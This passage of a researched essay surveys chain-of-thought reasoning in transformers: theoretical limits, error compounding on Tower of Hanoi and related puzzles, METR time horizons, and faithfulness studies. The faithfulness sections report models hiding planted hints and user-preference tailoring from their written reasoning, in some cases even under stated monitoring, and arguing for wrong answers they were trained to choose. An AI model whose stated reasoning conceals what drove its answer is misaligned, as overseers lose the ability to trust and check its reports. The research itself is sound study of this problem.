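A transformer may fail to learn a function that it could compute in principle, and parity is an example. Parity is in TC⁰, and researchers have constructed transformers that solve it without a chain of thought, but in practice training fails to find such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin's explanation that when every digit affects the answer, even slight changes to the weights ruin the solution, so training, which works by small adjustments, is unlikely to find it. A chain of thought makes parity much easier to learn. Multiplication poses a similar difficulty. When Amiri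 and colleagues trained a transformer to multiply 12-digit numbers directly, it did worst on the middle digits of the product, which depend on the most input digits.

Training often succeeds when the examples include the steps. Feng and colleagues trained transformers on worked solutions to their two school tasks. The models learned both tasks and could also solve somewhat longer problems than those in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this result, with a proof that transformers can learn chains of reasoning steps that carry over to longer problems.

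He and colleagues tested small transformers on the cups problem, using only the 60 rearrangements that take an even number of swaps, so that counting swaps wouldn't help find the answer. With a chain, four-layer networks were right every time on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. With filler in place of the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 rows. Networks whose chains recorded only every second row, or fewer, also did no better than guessing.

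Without a chain of thought, a two-layer network kept track of about the first 8 rearrangements, a four-layer network about 30 and an eight-layer network about 110. The theoretical limit is therefore real, but a deep network may not reach it on a short problem. A circuit with a fixed number of stages can solve another problem with 60 possible states, but networks trained on it without a chain of thought were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned the part of the answer that can be found by counting and did no better than chance on the rest.

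Large models trained on general text did much worse than the small specialized models. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models, released in 2025, the 60-state problem as a series of rotations of an object. The prompt listed the result of every rotation from every position, so each step was a single lookup. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B found the final position in 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% with eight. On longer problems, no Qwen3 model scored above 7.5%. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger and might do better, but these results show that a model can fall far short of what its design allows.

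### Writing a step and executing an instruction

Even a model that has learned the right procedure may not carry it out correctly. The transformer in the proofs always writes the required token, but sampling from a trained model sometimes produces a different one. If a model had an independent 99.9% chance of writing each row of cups correctly and didn't correct its errors, it would complete a thousand swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Setting the temperature to zero prevents errors caused by random sampling, but not those that occur because the model has learned the wrong continuation.

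An interpreter, the software that runs a program, has no such gap. In Python, one line handles the whole list, with positions numbered from zero:

`for i, j in swaps: row[i], row[j] = row[j], row[i]`

The programming language's rules define what this instruction does, so the interpreter carries out the millionth swap the same way as the first, unless the hardware fails or the interpreter has a bug. The interpreter needs no training on long lists, but as with the bolts, a wrong program still gives a wrong answer.

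### Does predicting the next token rule out reasoning?

A transformer with suitable weights can provably carry out any polynomial-time algorithm while producing one token at a time. If reasoning means working through steps that build on earlier ones, then a system that only predicts the next token can reason in principle, contrary to a common claim. However, if the usual conjectures hold, a transformer that has to answer at once cannot solve sufficiently long instances of some problems that are easy to solve step by step.

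*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues instead that a chain of thought is a constrained imitation of reasoning patterns from the training data. This is a claim about trained models, so theorems about what a model could compute with some choice of weights can't refute it. But a model can compute correctly by imitation. If it has learned to imitate the updating of the cups, and does it correctly for every row and every swap, it will get the right answer on lists it has never seen. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does this.

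The theorems also don't show that current models reason well, because they apply equally to an untrained transformer, which has random weights and writes gibberish.

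## What happens when a problem needs many steps?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, you move the top nine out of the way, move the largest, then move the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. Each move is easy, but a model that writes out the solution has to get all of them right.

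Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. As with the cups, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so for an even chance of solving it, the model needs $p^{1023} = 0.5$, or about 99.93% accuracy per move.

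| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move | Accuracy per move for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99.46% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 99.73% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 99.93% |

The formula also gives the longest task a model can complete with success rate $s$, which is $n = \ln s / \ln p$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to argue that single-step tests can hide progress. A rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small on such a test, but the task length at which a model succeeds half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

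### What repairing mistakes would change

Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. Some steps are harder than others, a model's error rate may change as it goes along, and a model can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, include a term for recovery in their version of the calculation. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a correct solution goes wrong at the next step, and $c$ the chance that a wrong one gets back on track. The chance $s_n$ of being right after $n$ steps is then

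$$s_n = (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

which settles at $c/(c+\varepsilon)$ as the task gets longer. With a 1% error rate and no recovery, the chance of success falls to zero. If the model also has a 9% chance of recovering at each step, it levels off at 90%, however long the task.

Dziri and colleagues assume that $c$ is tiny because they have in mind lucky accidents, in which a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to a right one. A reasoning model that checks its own work could recover from mistakes much more often. But it has to find and fix them in its chain of thought, before it writes the answer, because a single illegal move in the final list of Hanoi moves counts as a failure.

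### Long multiplication in 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Without worked examples, ChatGPT multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell towards zero on larger problems. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps.

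To see where the calculations went wrong, the team compared each intermediate result with the correct one. They separated local errors, where the model makes a mistake with correct inputs, from propagated errors, where it calculates correctly with wrong inputs. In the bolt calculation, writing 328 × 80 = 26,420 is a local error, and the total of 93,988, which the model got by correctly adding that number to the others, is a propagated one. Propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones.

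Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data instead of applying a general method. Two findings support this. The pieces of calculation behind correct answers had appeared in the training data more often than those behind wrong answers. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of their correct answers had a mistake in the working. Propagated errors are weak evidence for the conclusion, since one slip by a pupil who knows long multiplication can also cause errors in later steps.

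More recent work has made falling accuracy weaker evidence that a model lacks a method for solving the problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) revisits the problem of choosing numbers from a list, but includes the algorithm in the prompt. As the lists got longer, every model's accuracy fell along the curve that the researchers expected if small random errors were accumulating.

### Apple's puzzles

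The best-known study of long problems came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step while the rules stayed the same:

- Tower of Hanoi.
- Checker Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a single row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. It takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves, or 24 with four of each colour.
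- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

The team compared two reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

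On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In its chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the solution to easy puzzles early and then went on exploring wrong alternatives. On harder puzzles, it found the solution only after many wrong attempts, and on the hardest, it often settled on an early wrong answer and did not correct it.

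The reasoning models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but surprisingly became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They expected this to help, because following a method should take less work than discovering one, but accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. For Hanoi, the models may already have known the algorithm, so supplying it would change little. The researchers answered that the models also failed to benefit on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. However, the pseudocode for Checker Jumping is a search procedure, in which the model tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends. The model still had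 to find the correct moves, so that experiment tested more than the ability to carry out known steps.

Compounding errors can explain part of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop abruptly between, say, six and nine disks. But the models' error rate was not constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, while on eight disks its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At the same error rate, most attempts at the larger puzzle would have got much further. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Individual moves must have been harder for the model in larger puzzles, although the rules were identical.

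The number of moves is also a poor predictor of which puzzle is harder. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 moves, but the same model failed it, sometimes as early as the fourth move.

### The objections and the replies

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments were at fault. He says Claude Opus largely wrote the comment. One of his objections was that the longer solutions exceeded the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits, but a thirteen-disk solution takes 82,000, which does not. In someone else's rerun, a model had also stopped partway through, writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

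Shojaee and colleagues responded by removing the puzzles with more than twelve disks. They pointed out that accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, far below the limit, and that the first mistake on ten disks typically came within about 100 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and attributes it to models stopping early. Stopping early could explain incomplete lists, but not illegal moves near the beginning.

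*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving legally back and forth without reaching the goal. The study made only ten attempts at each size, but it suggests that answer length was not the main obstacle.

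Random sampling was not the main cause of these failures. Other critics had blamed it because a long list gives many chances to pick a wrong token, so Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. The model failed at eight disks, whereas with sampling it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed only at nine.

The objection about River Crossing was correct. Puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases and replied that the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

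When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same two trips. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work.

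Lawsen also asked several models to write a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test the models' own reasoning, not their ability to get the right answer with tools.

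A program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks is no longer than one for three, so writing it tests only whether a model has learned the method. Writing out the 32,767 moves also tests whether the model can carry the method out. Lawsen's result suggests that the models had learned the method, perhaps by memorizing it. It doesn't show that they could carry it out, and a user who needs the moves but has no computer to run the program would still be left without them.

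### Newer models on long problems

Later studies found the same kind of failure in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi. It attributes the collapse on Hanoi to local errors that compound as each added disk doubles the length of the solution. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on logical circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both collapsed on deep circuits, even though every request ran to completion. With a tool for running code, their success rate per step stayed much steadier.

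*A model of errors in transformers* changed the Hanoi experiment to separate the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle, which Apple's experiment had increased together. The puzzle always had ten disks, and the researchers varied how many of the opening moves they asked for. They also shuffled the labels so that a memorized solution wouldn't help. Accuracy again collapsed on long answers, and the decline fitted their model, in which random errors accumulate. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that a collapse can occur without any sudden loss of the ability to reason.

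These experiments don't cover the leading models of late 2026, and the evidence on one of them, GPT-6 Astra, comes from short tasks. *Think Fast* (2026) introduced a set of tasks for models that answer without a chain of thought, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses it to test Astra. The model did much better on puzzles and other tasks that require several dependent steps. By a rough estimate, it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, but it scored too high for the tasks to measure its limit precisely. One of the puzzles, Tower of London, is related to Hanoi, but its solutions take at most seven moves. Astra could therefore improve on it and still fail to list a thousand moves correctly.

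### When a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and gives the model all the knowledge it needs, so the model only has to execute the instructions. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words with a number for each, such as 12 for "apple" and −40 for "chair". The model starts at zero, receives one word per turn, and adds that word's number to a running total. If the first two words are "chair" and "apple", the total is −40 after the first turn and −28 after the second.

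Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right over 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed correct for more turns than smaller ones, although a task this simple needs no extra knowledge.

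The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption that $p$ is constant. (A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.) To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and after many mistakes, another mistake is a plausible continuation.

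Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed almost perfect for 100 turns if their history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models avoided this problem and were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest two explanations: reinforcement learning rewards success on the task rather than just continuing the text, and the model works out each turn afresh, without its earlier chains of thought. Removing the earlier turns also helped non-thinking models, but telling them to check their answers didn't solve the problem completely.

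*LEAD* (2026) studies an extreme version of this idea, in which the model sees only the current position of a puzzle and writes one move and the resulting position. With voting on every step, models using this approach have completed a million Tower of Hanoi moves. But starting fresh is not always enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the puzzle into short stages.

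Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 never corrected a mistake, its result would imply about one error per 10,000 steps. However, the task is easier than tracking cups or disks because a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups.

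They think Apple's results show failures of execution, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues count the ability to carry out logical steps as part of reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means.

### Half-lives for longer tasks

The steps in a task are hard to count outside puzzles, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half the tasks that take an expert two hours,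 but the horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work unattended.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the results with a version of $p^n$ for continuous time. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, and any failure is final. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

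where $T_{50}$ is its 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: an agent with an even chance of completing a day's work has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work. The formula also predicts the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, it gives

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take humans 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts 19 minutes for 80% success, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. For 99% success, his model predicts 51 seconds.

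The fit is much worse for newer models. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about 0.07. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, but the ratio would stay below 0.1 even if that correction applied only to the 50% figure. Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as saying that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on.

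Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this either, because tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. If an agent has a 10% chance of failing each hour on half of all tasks and a 90% chance on the other half, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks, since (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, and 41% of two-hour tasks, since (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. With a constant 50% hourly failure rate on every task, it would complete only 25% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore appears to fall sharply in the second hour, although it stays constant within each task.

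Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether failure rates fall during a task. In this example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 41% of one-hour tasks, which is exactly its success rate on a single run of a two-hour task. The two figures match for any mixture of constant failure rates. If failure rates fell during each task, two successes in a row on a one-hour task would be less common than one success on a two-hour task.

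Zhao compared METR's repeated runs with this prediction and found no clear sign that failure rates fall during a task for any model. For five leading models on the first version of METR's tasks, two successes in a row were more common than they would be if failure rates were constant. This may mean that failure rates rise during a task, but the pattern could also arise if human time is a poor guide to difficulty. On the newer version of the tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which METR's data can't confirm.

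METR's latest horizons are uncertain, partly because its current tasks are too short to measure the strongest models reliably. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR's trend fits exclude models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. The estimates also reduce results on 228 tasks to a single number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes the whole curve of success against the time tasks take humans as a more complete summary.

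The 80% figure is especially sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which allowing for tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by a factor of about ten. Estimates of the 99% horizon are even less reliable, and they matter most to anyone who wants to leave an agent to work alone.

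## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reader can check a chain of thought as an argument or treat it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. If every line of the warehouse calculation is correct and the lines answer the question, then 93,808 is the right number of bolts, however the network arrived at it. A machine-checked proof works the same way. But many chains run to thousands of tokens, or rest on judgements that nobody can check by calculation, and then the reader has to rely on the chain as an explanation. A doctor who reads a model's reasons for a diagnosis may assume that the model would have given a different diagnosis if a blood test had been normal, and that nothing outside the listed reasons influenced it. If those assumptions are wrong, examining the reasons is a poor way to check the diagnosis, though the reasons may still make it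 more convincing.

A chain of thought can have valid steps, an answer that depends on those steps, and a full account of what influenced the model, and it can have any of these without the others. If a model has memorized 93,808 and then writes out correct working, the steps are valid but the answer doesn't depend on them. If it writes 328 × 80 = 26,420 and so answers 93,988, the answer depends on an invalid step. If the prompt mentions that the manager expects 99,223, the model may argue for subtracting 19 bolts without mentioning the manager's influence. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain reflects what produced the answer. It covers whether the answer depends on the steps and whether the chain discloses what influenced the model, but not whether the steps are valid, so a faithful chain can still be wrong.

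### Planting a hint

Researchers can't yet read a model's reasoning directly from the network, so they change something and observe the effect. One method is to add a hint to the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the answers to the worked examples, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The models' answers followed these features, but their explanations never mentioned them.

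In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or fake metadata containing the answer. When an answer relied on a hint, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1. For a group of hints that included one about unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just due to brevity.

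In another experiment, the team rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios their chains of thought mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a model given a hint pointing to fish writes a long argument that fish increases the risk of cancer. A reader who knew the subject could find the fault in that argument but would not learn from it why the model chose fish.

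### Higher rates in 2026, and a problem of measurement

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 exam-style questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond and six types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, he counted the hint as influential and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain acknowledged it. Overall, 69.7% of these chains did, far more than in Anthropic's study.

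| Model | Study | Influenced answers whose chain acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| QwQ-32B | Young | 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 are 36 percentage points apart. To explain the gap, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. When he replaced one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, with a keyword search followed by a vote of three other models, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%, which moved it from seventh place to first. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret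 without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

Acknowledgment rates also varied with the type of hint. Chains acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Part of that gap may be due to chance, because Young ran each question once with each hint, and a model can switch answers without being influenced by the hint. When he gave no verbal hint and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches that followed the "earlier conversation" hint were accidental, the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50%.

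A model may also omit a hint from its written reasoning because there is nothing in the hint to object to. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Users who see only the final answer learn even less about hints. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer omits most of a long chain anyway.

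Text other than the user's question can influence an agent's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks such as advising on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contained evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. This evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. The researchers counted a chain of thought as faithful only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer, so mentioning the preference wasn't enough.

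All 15 models stated this decision less often when the evidence came from a tool and when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. However, the answers matched the planted preference only 43% to 58% of the time across conditions. Each preference had two sides, so some answers probably matched by chance, and in those cases the model had no tailoring to report.

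### Contradictory answers without a hint

Tests with planted hints are contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked the reverse in a separate conversation. If it quotes lengths to support both answers, at least one chain of reasoning contains a false statement. A single contradictory pair could be due to random sampling, but if this happens repeatedly, a leaning towards "yes" has probably determined which lengths the model quotes. The paper found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely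 faithful.

### Changing the steps and watching the answer

The other main method tests whether the answer depends on the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected chains of thought from a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tests. When they deleted the chain, fewer than 10% of answers changed on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% changed on a set of algebra problems. When they inserted mistakes instead, the tests ranked in nearly the same order by how many answers changed. The answer to one algebra problem clearly depended on the chain. After the team changed 24% to 20% in the working, the model continued to a result of 6% instead of the correct 7.2% and, as 6% was not among the options, chose 4.67%.

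Those chains were about four sentences long. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran similar experiments on the much longer chains of nine open-weight reasoning models. They used only problems that all nine had solved, including 600 from mathematics olympiads. They cut each model's own correct chain at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model generate eight continuations. The changes included adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and paraphrasing the chain up to that point.

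In most cases, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early changes did more harm than late ones. The models often reacted visibly to the changes. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, one model continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem.

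The paraphrase did the most consistent harm, even though it kept the meaning of the steps. It removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. After an early paraphrase, four of five models wrote chains about 60% shorter. Accuracy therefore depended partly on expressions of doubt, which a reader checking the mathematics would ignore. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference, perhaps because their four-sentence chains contained fewer such expressions.

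In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report more damage. They gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or altered in one of five ways, and asked them to finish it. In one example, the supplied working contained the error 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of the correct 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a similar error in another problem, labelled it a typo and recalculated.

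| Model | Drop in accuracy after wrong arithmetic | Drop after a change of units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 58 points | 33 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56 points | 11 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25 points | 20 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 points | 8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 points | 7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 2 points |

Missing steps, irrelevant additions and false claims about the problem author's opinion had much smaller effects, averaging 3 points or less. The results for units are harder to interpret because some questions don't specify which unit the answer should be in.

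These findings conflict less than they seem to, because large models mostly recovered in both studies and the largest losses in *Fragile Thoughts* came from small ones. The tasks also differed, since von Recum and colleagues had each model continue its own chain of reasoning, while Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied the beginning of someone else's solution, which a model might reasonably accept as correct.

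### Did the model repair the step or never need it?

Suppose researchers change a step in the bolt calculation to 328 × 80 = 26,420 and the model still answers 93,808. It may have detected the error and redone the multiplication, or it may have worked out the answer from the question without using that line. A robustness score is the same in both cases, but the model makes good use of its written steps only in the first. In the second, the steps don't affect the answer, so checking them doesn't show how the model reached it.

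Von Recum and colleagues' experiments suggest that the models were reading and repairing their chains. Expressions of doubt rose immediately after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery also lengthened the chain, by 9% to 32% after a wrong step in eight of the nine models and by at least 53% after a Wikipedia paragraph in all nine. On logic problems where the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated chain early on, adding the word "Wait" after the change raised the share of problems solved in most continuations by about 20 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.2 was doing this on GSM8K, because a strong model can solve such easy problems from the question alone.

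*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) proposes adding a control to tests that alter steps in a model's written reasoning, in which the model answers the same question without any written reasoning. If it does almost as well, we can't tell from its robustness to altered steps whether it uses them.

Garcia also found the opposite problem, where a model appears to depend on the steps but only copies the answer. Worked solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia corrupted the last third of these solutions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. After he removed the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. He then gave models solutions with correct steps and a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong line in 63% to 100% of cases, a 14-billion-parameter model did so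 in 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%.

These experiments show how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it writes one. When Garcia tested models partway through writing their own chains, fewer than 5% had settled on the final answer. The models were therefore probably not writing the chains to justify an answer they had chosen at the outset. Garcia worked alone and tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters.

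### Training on meaningless steps

Subbarao Kambhampati's group questions whether the meaning of the steps matters at all. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems paired with traces, which record the steps a formal solver took. Because the solver follows fixed rules, a program can check every step in a trace the model writes. Models trained on correct traces did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes reached a correct solution through an invalid trace.

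The researchers also trained models on corrupted traces, whose steps were unrelated to the accompanying problem. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on problems unlike those in training. A position paper from the group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), suggests that the benefit of training on traces may come from any consistent pattern that the model can learn to reproduce. It also reports that reinforcement learning of the kind used for DeepSeek-R1 made solutions more accurate without necessarily making traces more valid. That is unsurprising when the reward depends only on the final answer.

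The important result is that correct answers can come with invalid steps even when a model was trained only on valid ones. The result about corrupted traces is harder to extend to other problems. He and colleagues proved that a chain unrelated to the problem can't record the cups' positions after each swap. So either the problems in the corrupted-trace study didn't require such a running record, or the models' traces carried information in a form that people wouldn't recognize. The models in that study were also trained from scratch on a narrow kind of formal problem, whereas a large language model has first learned from ordinary text, in which the meaning of a sentence constrains what follows.

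### Do hard problems force a model to use its steps?

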